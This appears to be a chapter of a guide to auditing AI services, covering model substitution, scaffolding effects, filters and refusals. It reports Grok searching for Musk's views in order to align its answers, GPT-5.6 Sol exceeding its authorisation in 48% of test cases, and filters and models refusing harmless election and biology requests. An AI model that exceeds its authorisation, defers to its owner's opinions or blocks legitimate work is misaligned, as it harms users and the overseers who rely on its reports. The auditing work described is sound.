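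Grok had no known instruction to do this. When Willison asked it for its system prompt and its search tool's instructions, neither text mentioned Musk, and the prompt asked for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but xAI's explanation a few days later supported it. The company wrote, much as Willison had guessed, that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, knew that xAI had built it, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

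The answers varied with the search. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison with a table. These are single runs, and Grok's answers vary between runs anyway, so they don't prove that the search results decided the answers. A company could test this by recording the search results from one run and feeding them into another. If Grok changed its answer whenever it received the other set, the results would be decisive, but if it kept giving the same answer, the searches might have had little effect.

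xAI fixed the problem through the prompt. Besides the line requiring independent analysis, it told Grok not to search the web or X when users asked about its identity, behaviour or preferences, as Willison noted. Such searches had caused a second problem, in which users asked for Grok's surname and it found a meme about "MechaHitler". In both cases the company changed one component, the prompt, to stop another, the model, from misusing a third. An audit of the prompt alone, before the change, would have found an apparently sensible instruction to consult many sources.

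Outsiders found this quickly because Grok displayed its searches. If it had shown only the word "Israel", they would have had to guess where the answer came from.

### Comparing two sets of answers

No such display exists for a silent change of model, but a user can compare a service's answers with those of the model it is supposed to run. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, develops this idea as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. The test compares distributions of answers, so it allows for a model that answers the same prompt differently each time.

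One measure of the gap between two such sets is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

In this formula, x and x′ are two answers from the genuine model, y and y′ are two from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is an average over many pairs. The gap is large when answers are more similar to others from the same source than to answers from the other source.

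Suppose the genuine model calls an application complete 80% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers match 68% of the time when both come from the genuine model, 52% when both come from the service, and 56% when one comes from each. The squared gap is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08. If the service ran the genuine model, the gap would be zero apart from chance variation.

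To allow for chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and measure the gap again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a gap chance alone tends to produce. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a gap as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the genuine model.

For longer answers, k can measure how similar two strings of text are. Using a simple measure of this similarity and an average of ten answers per prompt, Gao, Liang and Guestrin detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, so in the middle case the test caught the alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so the researchers could compare each service's answers with those of a genuine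 copy. The answers differed for 11 services. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only one or two such results on average.

Hosts that start from the same weights can produce different outputs for several reasons. One may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation. Another may add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made, or train the model further. A test that finds a difference doesn't identify the reason, and some differences may be harmless. The 2024 figures are too old to describe any host today, but the problem they revealed applies to any organisation that chooses between hosts on price because they list the same model name.

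*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known commercial models. It tested eight model configurations at three of these services, using questions on mathematics, science and safety. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both gave answers statistically different from the official models' on the maths and science questions. A second method, which identifies a model from its characteristic responses to chosen prompts, gave broadly similar results.

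Passing the test does not prove that a service always runs the genuine model, since it could run that model for maths and a cheaper one for everything else. With a closed model, the tester has to use the developer's official service as the reference, and so can catch a reseller but not the developer. A customer who suspects the developer can only compare today's answers with answers saved earlier, and a difference might have an innocent cause such as a new system prompt.

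### Meeting a substitution and recognising it

Routers usually divert only some requests, which makes detection much harder. Suppose a router sends a random 5% of requests to another model. The chance that n requests include at least one diverted request is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 requests and 95% for 60. Reaching the same chances with a smaller share takes many more requests.

| Share of requests diverted | Requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
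| --- | --- |
| 16% (Sonnet 4 at its worst hour) | 18 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 in early August 2025) | 373 |
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon Bedrock) | 1,663 |
| 0.03% (Fable 5's planned limit) | 9,985 |

These numbers hold only if each request has the same chance, independent of the others. With sticky routing, 60 messages in one conversation may be little more informative than one, so a tester should start a new conversation for each request and spread the requests over several days. The last row is also misleading because Fable's limit depended on the subject. A tester could have sent 10,000 questions about cooking without triggering it, while a few about training large models might have been enough.

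Encountering a substitution is also much easier than detecting it. Suppose the hardship assistant's usual model handles 90% of applications correctly and the substitute handles 70%. If 5% of requests go to the substitute, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. A tester who marks answers as right or wrong would need nearly 15,000 requests to each version of the service for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If every request went to the substitute, about 60 to each would be enough. A small diverted share is also hard to detect with the MMD, because the squared MMD is proportional to the square of that share. In the earlier example, diverting only 5% of requests would give a squared MMD of 0.0002 instead of 0.08.

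Diverted requests are easier to recognize when they produce distinctive errors. A single Thai character in an English answer, for example, is a strong hint that something is wrong. If one diverted answer in ten contained such an error, a user would have a 26% chance of seeing one in 60 requests and a 95% chance in about 600. A competent smaller model would seldom make such an obvious error. Most of its answers would be good, and the occasional bad one would look like one of the larger model's ordinary mistakes.

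The company running the service can record the model, the server and every tool call for each request, but the model's name alone may not be enough to find a fault. In August 2025, an entry reading "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been correct for every request that went to the wrong servers, and the fault would have been visible only in the server's configuration.

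## Check the scaffolding around the model

Scaffolding, the software that runs a model in steps, matters most for agents, which may call the model dozens of times in one task. Researchers often call scaffolding a harness, and many count the system prompt as part of it, so their measurements partly cover the prompt.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the university lets the hardship assistant work through applications overnight and pay small grants itself. For the student who wants 400 euros, the scaffolding sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and her application. The model writes a plan to check her enrolment, read her bank statement, compare her income with the ceiling, and then pay or refuse.

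The model next outputs a tool call to look up her enrolment. If the model misplaces a bracket, one program will prompt it to try again, while another will treat the faulty call as the final answer.

The scaffolding applies its permission rules before running anything. They might allow every lookup but hold any payment above 300 euros until an officer approves it. Under those rules, the student will get nothing that night even if the model concludes that she qualifies.

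Code determines how much of a tool's result the model receives. A program that cuts every document after 20 pages could remove the page of the bank statement that shows her rent. Code also usually sets the number of automatic retries when a tool fails, although the model may then try another approach.

The record of the task grows with each step until it reaches a size limit and has to be shortened. Some scaffolds discard the oldest text, and others replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. With a limit of 175,000 characters and steps of 4,000 characters, the record has room for 43 steps. A scaffold that discards old text then starts to lose the beginning of the case, perhaps including the student's explanation of why her income looks high. The model may write the summary, but the scaffold's code determines when it does so and whether the original remains available.

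The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, asks a person a question or reaches a limit, such as 50 steps. If the case needs 60 steps, the model can't finish it, however capable it is. Code also determines whether the university records the unfinished case as "pending" or "refused".

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe the loop with two expressions:

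aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ)) and sₜ₊₁ = C(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is everything the system has stored at step t, and c(sₜ) is the part that the scaffolding shows the model. The model π produces an action aₜ, a tool returns an observation oₜ, and the scaffolding C combines them into the next state. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovering from errors and staying on course over a long task are properties of C and not of the model. That conclusion goes a little too far, since a model can detect its own mistake or write itself a useful note, although it can use the note later only if the scaffolding shows it the note again.

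### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. People can solve all of them, and the score compares how many actions an AI needs with how many people need. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, originally tested every model with the same plain scaffolding.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this scaffolding discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific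 settings to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both setups. ARC Prize's standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

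| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
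| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, changing the scaffolding added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. The scaffolding also determined how much the effort setting mattered. Scores varied by 45 points across effort levels with the standard setup, but by only about 3 with the adapter. A tester who had used only the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters.

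In November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The gap had narrowed to about 30 points, though the adapter could not have raised the score above 100%.

Mixing scores from the two setups exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets, itself included, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the standard setup. On that setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

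Neither setup gives the "true" score. The adapter is closer to what people get in ChatGPT and Codex, where OpenAI uses the same two settings. The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between companies, and may be closer to the product of a customer that writes its own memory code. The adapter is also harder to audit, because it carries reasoning forward in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.

### Other comparisons with the model held fixed

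ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on memory, so it may be an extreme case. A broader study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), included 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. It compared scaffolds built for a particular kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing software. The general-purpose one was usually cheaper.

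Zhang and colleagues cite results from the leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software problems with the specialised scaffold and 34% with the general one. On web tasks, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. Kapoor and colleagues also report that one web agent cost $171 to test and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Those agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the example doesn't show how much of the cost difference came from either.

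Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they put three models into three scaffolds and gave each combination the same 100 software problems twice, with the same limits on steps and time. The minimal scaffold had no retries and no compression of old text. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Problems solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
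| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues also count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swapped order. That evidence is weaker because three of the six depend on a half-point gap, or one run in 200.

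*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Across 642 software tasks, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, while the model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. The scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are. If half of all runs succeed and two scaffolds get equal numbers of runs, a gap of d between their success rates explains d² of the variance. A gap of 5 points explains only 0.25%, and a gap of 16 points about 2.6%. On the same scale, the scaffolds in Zhang and colleagues' experiment explain roughly 0.8% and the models 0.1%. The two studies are not so far apart on scaffolds but differ much more on models. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models that were close together on a public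 leaderboard, so their ratio of 7.8 is weak evidence about a choice between a strong model and a weak one.

Better models may depend less on scaffolding. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on a software benchmark depending on the scaffold, while the range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range mixes two models, so the effect of the scaffold alone may be even smaller. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that complex scaffolds generally add less as models improve, although very weak models can't use them well. GPT-6 Astra's 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 are a clear exception. A strong model can often make up for a missing feature, but it can't recover information that the scaffold's code has deleted.

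An average can also hide changes in individual cases. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. Two versions of the hardship assistant with different scaffolds could both handle 90% of applications correctly but fail different students. The university would see the same totals, even though the scaffold had decided the outcome for every student whose result changed.

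### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began reporting that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the product.

| Change | In use | Effect that Anthropic reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results in internal tests, much shorter waits |
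| Code that deleted old reasoning from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| A prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 directly would have found no decline. Only the prompt has a published measurement, and the prompt can't explain the complaints from March because Anthropic introduced it in mid-April.

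The memory fault is the clearest case of code determining what an agent does. Anthropic wanted to make it faster and cheaper for users to resume a session after more than an hour, so it wrote code to clear the old reasoning once. A bug made the code clear it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see that it had edited a file, but not why. The deletions also stopped the software from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner.

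The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards it had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed for context, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

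Anthropic found the prompt's effect through a replacement test, removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. The test was especially useful because the new prompt arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. The 3% drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new model was not the cause.

Some users had kept enough data to investigate themselves. InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic has not confirmed all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms closely match the company's account. Users can investigate like this only when the product gives them a detailed log.

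### What a safety result covers

A system card reports how a model behaved in particular configurations, but customers then build their own. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra in none. On launch day the makers of Devin, a coding agent, were already putting Astra into their own scaffolding. The result is encouraging for them, but they can't assume it holds with Devin's tools, permissions and memory.

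Results can also fail to transfer because the tested version was stronger than the released one. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model that, according to OpenAI, used more computing power than the released version. A customer who relied on the preview's score would have expected too much of the released model.

To judge whether a result applies to another product, the customer needs a record of what the tester used. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for this purpose, which covers tools, memory, retries, checks, permissions and the points at which a person has to approve an action. The most important entries for a safety test are probably these:

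| Entry | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold | Exact version and build, with the prompts it adds | Anthropic's staff and its customers used different builds |
| Tools | Every tool, its description and its version | In one case cutting 15 tools to 2 raised success from 80% to 100% |
| Permissions | What the agent can do alone and what needs approval | The hardship assistant may pay a grant or only recommend it |
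| Memory | What the code keeps, summarises and deletes | Astra's score rose by 36 points |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time, cost and attempts | The released o3 had less computing power than the preview |
| Reasoning setting | The level used, and whether it was the default | Astra scored 17.5% on low and 62.7% on max in the standard setup |
| Date and model | When the test ran, the model's version and who hosted it | Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name |

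Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers had replaced a model's weights without notice. The tester should keep the full logs as well as the version number, because logs can reveal faults that a version number can't. The researchers discovered from their logs that one benchmark's official scaffold contained examples from the test, and they had to discard runs they had already paid for.

A complete record shows differences, but not which of them matter. To find out which ones do, Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in each of two scaffolds. A customer with one model could start by running the developer's safety test in its own product. If the results differ from the developer's, the customer can change the tools, memory and permissions one at a time to find out why.

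### Does a strong test set an upper limit?

Developers can't test every product their customers might build, but they can test the model with the best scaffolding available, plenty of computing power and safeguards off. If it still can't carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, weaker products based on it presumably can't either.

The reasoning is sound if the tester's scaffolding is at least as good for that task as anything a user will build, and the tester's budget is at least as large as any user's. It is most convincing when the model fails by a wide margin and several skilled teams have tried to improve the result. The limit may also become outdated, because other people's scaffolding can improve even if the model stays the same.

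A tester can easily set the limit too low. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a fair result for a plain setup, but two settings that OpenAI already used in its products nearly tripled that score. Later work can also improve on a scaffold that was good to begin with. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated search for better scaffolding that raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Adding every available tool does not guarantee the strongest result either, since some agents do better with fewer.

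Retries can break the limit without any improvement in the model's skill. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, a test with ten attempts will probably record no successes. A scaffold that makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most when the software can detect which attempt worked, as it often can when the aim is to break into a computer.

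If a better scaffold appears, a developer can repeat the test, but only the developer of a closed model can then restrict access. A developer that has released its model's weights can't take back the copies, so it needs a wider safety margin from the start.

Even a correct upper limit on a model's ability doesn't limit accidents, because weaker scaffolding can make an agent both less capable and more likely to do damage. An assistant that pays hardship grants to students might have good memory in a test and pay each grant once. In a product that deleted its record of earlier payments, the same model might pay a student twice.

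## Check the filters before and after the model

When the hardship assistant tells the student "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the model may have written the sentence, or a filter may have sent it without passing her request to the model. She sees the same words in both cases. If the filter refused her by mistake, only whoever runs it can correct it.

### Where a refusal can come from

An input classifier is a program, usually a small AI model, that estimates how likely a request is to be harmful. Its operator chooses the score at which it blocks requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they are less likely to miss harmful ones. Users experience this margin, in Anthropic's words, "as a model refusing to respond".

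An output classifier checks the model's answer. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). A user who sees an answer vanish halfway can guess that a filter removed it, but if the replacement arrives before any text appears, it looks like an ordinary refusal by the model.

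A keyword block searches for words on a list and returns a fixed reply when it finds one. It cannot distinguish a student who writes that her rent is killing her from one who is in danger. Identical wording every time suggests a keyword block, but a model can also learn a stock reply in training. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT appeared to give canned refusals, which could have come from either a keyword block or training.

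Regional rules depend on where a request seems to come from. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put sensitive statements to 15 models in 13 languages, connecting to the online models through 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when the researchers connected through India, about 35% through Germany and 29% through Brazil. They did not repeat each query, and they could not tell whether Google had a rule for each country or something else caused the differences.

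Account-level restrictions vary by user. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features of its Astra model to a small group of testers. Someone outside such a group might conclude from a refusal that the model can't do the task.

The operator's own records can usually settle which filter acted, provided it keeps them.

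| Filter | What the student might see | Record that would identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input classifier | A polite refusal | A log showing that the model never received the request |
| Output classifier | A refusal, or an answer that disappears | The model's original answer |
| Keyword block | The same sentence every time | The list and the word that matched |
| Regional rule | A refusal, or a notice that the service is unavailable | The country that the software assigned to the request |
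| Account restriction | A refusal, or an offer to upgrade | The account's permissions on that date |

### Forty refusals in the audit, 88 for the users

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests. The model declines 40 and answers the other 960, and an output filter blocks 5% of those answers, which is 48. Users therefore get 88 non-answers:

40 + 0.05 × (1,000 − 40) = 88

An audit of the model alone finds 40 of the 88 and misses the 48 (55%) that the filter causes.

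Turning off the filter would produce 48 more answers. Stopping the model from declining requests would probably produce fewer than 40 more, because the requests it declines now are likely to be the riskier ones and the filter might block 30 of the resulting answers. In that case, only ten more students would get a reply.

A better model can also come with stricter filters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But it also warned that the extra checks around Astra would sometimes mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or end it, even when the work is unrelated to security. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT and Codex ask the user to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. If a new model declined 20 of 1,000 requests instead of 40, and the filter's block rate rose from 5% to 8%, refusals in an audit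 of the model would halve, but users would get about 98 non-answers instead of 88.

### Who bears the mistakes

Suppose staff read the 48 blocked answers and find that 30 were harmless. Those 30 are only 3% of all requests, which the university might consider acceptable until staff separate the requests by language.

| Language | Requests | Harmless answers blocked | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
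| English | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Arabic | 100 | 21 | 21% |
| Both | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

Arabic speakers sent 10% of the requests but were affected by 70% of the mistakes. A small random check could easily miss this. A random sample of fifty requests would include about five in Arabic, and there is a 31% chance that none of those five would involve a mistake. The university should draw a separate sample for each language and have people who read that language judge it.

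It should also state what its percentage is a percentage of. The same 30 mistakes are 3% of all requests but 63% of blocked requests. When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter blocks will be harmless. The second figure can therefore look very bad even when most users never notice the filter.

The effect of filters can differ as much between subjects as between languages. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The overall score was 75.14% when a weaker model answered the questions that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged, and 74.92% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. A customer who looked only at the overall score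 would have thought the filters made almost no difference, even though a biologist would have found the product close to unusable.

Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules, with comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. That is a big improvement, but it is hard to interpret without the original rate, because an 85% cut could take the rate from 40% to 6% or from 4% to 0.6%.

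Lipphardt and colleagues found refusals or evasions in 33.8% of replies to Zulu prompts, 27.6% for German and 22.4% for Portuguese. They suspect that models respond more cautiously in Zulu because they were trained on little Zulu text. The statements in the prompts were chosen to provoke a reaction, so these are not rates of wrongful blocking. They also counted a reply as "soft moderation" if it disagreed politely with a hateful remark, which many people would call a good answer.

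### Election questions in ten languages

A 2024 field study found that a filter's coverage was uneven. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that audits online platforms, had earlier found factual errors in 30% of Microsoft Copilot's answers to simple election questions. After that finding and a request for information from the European Commission, Microsoft and Google added filters, which AI Forensics calls "moderation layers", that made their chatbots refuse questions about elections.

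*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisation tested them. The team wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. Native speakers checked translations into nine other languages, and software put each question to Copilot twice in each language, for 2,000 queries in all. For the European election, Copilot refused 93% of the questions in English, 28% in Dutch and 23% in Greek. For the US election, it refused 96% in English and 20% in German. With 100 queries per language for each election, gaps of 70 points are too large to be due to chance.

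The team tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand with 100 queries in five languages. Gemini answered only 2% of the election questions, while ChatGPT answered most of them. The researchers also asked Copilot questions that were identical except for their keywords. In Dutch, Copilot refused 39% of the questions with European election terms and 74% of those with American election terms.

Stanusch and colleagues consider strict refusal safer than letting a chatbot make mistakes about an election. On that view, Greek speakers were the group Microsoft failed. But a voter who asks how to register and gets a refusal also goes without useful information, and the refusal rate alone can't show which group was worse off. To find out, someone would have to check how many of the Greek answers were correct.

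Three months later the team repeated 50 of the European questions in four languages. Refusal rates had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and all four languages were now at roughly 30%. Microsoft had narrowed the gap between languages by reducing refusals where they were most common. The researchers discovered the change by chance.

AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that studied chatbots before three state elections in 2024, reported that its work had substantially improved Copilot's election safeguards in German, which the AI Forensics retest did not cover. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* found that ChatGPT's new search feature handled election questions inconsistently, and that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's claims about its safeguards without access to usage data.

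To track such changes, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeated its tests on Wikipedia articles from July to September 2025. OpenAI's moderation service, a filter it offers to developers, flagged 2.4% of the material. DeepSeek's rates were 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. These averages were similar, but the systems flagged or refused different subjects. Refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, were concentrated on American politicians, with Joe Biden ranked first.

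### DeepSeek on its own servers and elsewhere

DeepSeek is a rare case in which a model can be tested without its filters, because anyone can download the weights and run them without the company's servers. If the filters caused all the political refusals, the downloaded model would answer the same questions.

*R1dacted* (2025) studied censorship in the downloadable R1 model and collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger it. It then tested the same prompts on an older DeepSeek model, V3, running on Microsoft's cloud. V3 gave template-like answers favourable to China 1,296 times (12.9%) and refused 48 times (0.5%). A filter in Microsoft's service might explain some of the refusals, but Microsoft had no obvious reason to make answers favourable to China. The low rates don't show that V3 is generally more open, since the researchers had selected prompts that R1 censored.

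*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 often-censored topics. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more words related to the question. The study treats this as a sign that the model itself suppresses information. Some of the difference would probably appear on any topic, because reasoning tends to be longer than the answer.

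Lipphardt and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running DeepSeek's V3 both on their own server and through DeepSeek's API. The hosted version evaded 26.8% of statements and refused 3.5%, while the local one evaded 23.2% and refused 4%. The gap was much larger for statements about religion in China, where the hosted version refused or evaded 41.4% and the local one about 24%. The paper's abstract and conclusion report the opposite, but its detailed results consistently show more moderation in the hosted version. If the effects of the weights and the hosting add up, the weights account for more than half of the hosted version's moderation of statements about religion in China, and DeepSeek's hosting accounts for the rest.

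A filter could have caused the gap, but so could a hidden prompt or different settings. The comparison also used the API, so it leaves out anything that DeepSeek adds only in its app, where answers are overwritten. Moderated replies from online models took a median of 3.3 seconds, against 6.0 for other replies, and Lipphardt and colleagues suggest from this that filters act early. But the moderated replies were also shorter, at 398 characters against 906. They arrived at about 120 characters a second and the others at about 150, so their length could explain the whole difference in speed.

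*Six misconceptions about large language models* concludes that R1's censorship is neither separable from the model nor a permanent part of it. It adds that outsiders cannot tell which behaviour comes from a closed model and which comes from its filter. A difference between two products that use the same closed model can still be informative. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Gemini's public chat page refused clearly more often than most of the other models tested, which the study attributes to its safety filters.

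### Grok's image tools in January 2026

xAI used three kinds of restriction on Grok within a week. Users of X had been asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs, and researchers found that it was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

The first restriction depended on whether the user paid. By 9 January, Grok was replying to non-subscribers on X that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the restriction did not apply to image editing in Grok's separate app and website. Critics called the measure insulting and ineffective.

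On 14 January X announced two more restrictions. One was a content block intended to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It applied to subscribers too. The other was a regional rule against generating such images where they are illegal, as DW reported. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms the announcement and its date.

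The next day, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that several reports suggested the editing block was not yet working. The delay may have been short, but a regulator who relied on the announcement would have been wrong about the product that day. A single test covers only one of the 12 combinations of account type (two), product (X, the app or the website) and legal setting (two).

### Tests with the safeguards off

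Users can also get less than a published test suggests. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a test in which models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5%.

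In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the models in public use. Disabling them was sensible for a capability test, because with the safeguards on, AISI would not have known whether a failure meant that the model lacked the skill or that a filter had stopped it.

| Test | Question it answers |
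| --- | --- |
| Safeguards off | What could people do with the model if the filters failed or someone stole the weights? |
| Safeguards on, ordinary requests | What does the public get, and how often do the filters block harmless work? |
| Safeguards on, skilled attackers | How hard is it to defeat the filters? |
| The same requests with safeguards on and off | Which non-answers do the filters cause? |

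A headline about a test run with safeguards off can mislead in both directions. An ordinary subscriber can't just ask ChatGPT to repeat the attack on Zero Energy, but that depends heavily on the filters continuing to work. Some people outside the developer do get models with fewer restrictions. For instance, Anthropic gives selected organisations Claude Mythos 5 for defensive work, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. For such users, a test with safeguards off may be closer to what they can access.

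For the third question, Anthropic reports that the US government, AISI and private organisations helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. It reports that nobody found a method that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. These tests are much better evidence about the filters than Fable 5's scores on science questions, but they don't measure how many harmless requests the filters block.

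Results measured with safeguards on also become outdated sooner. The 55.56% that Vals AI reported for Fable 5 on science questions has probably been outdated since August, when Anthropic replaced the biology classifier.

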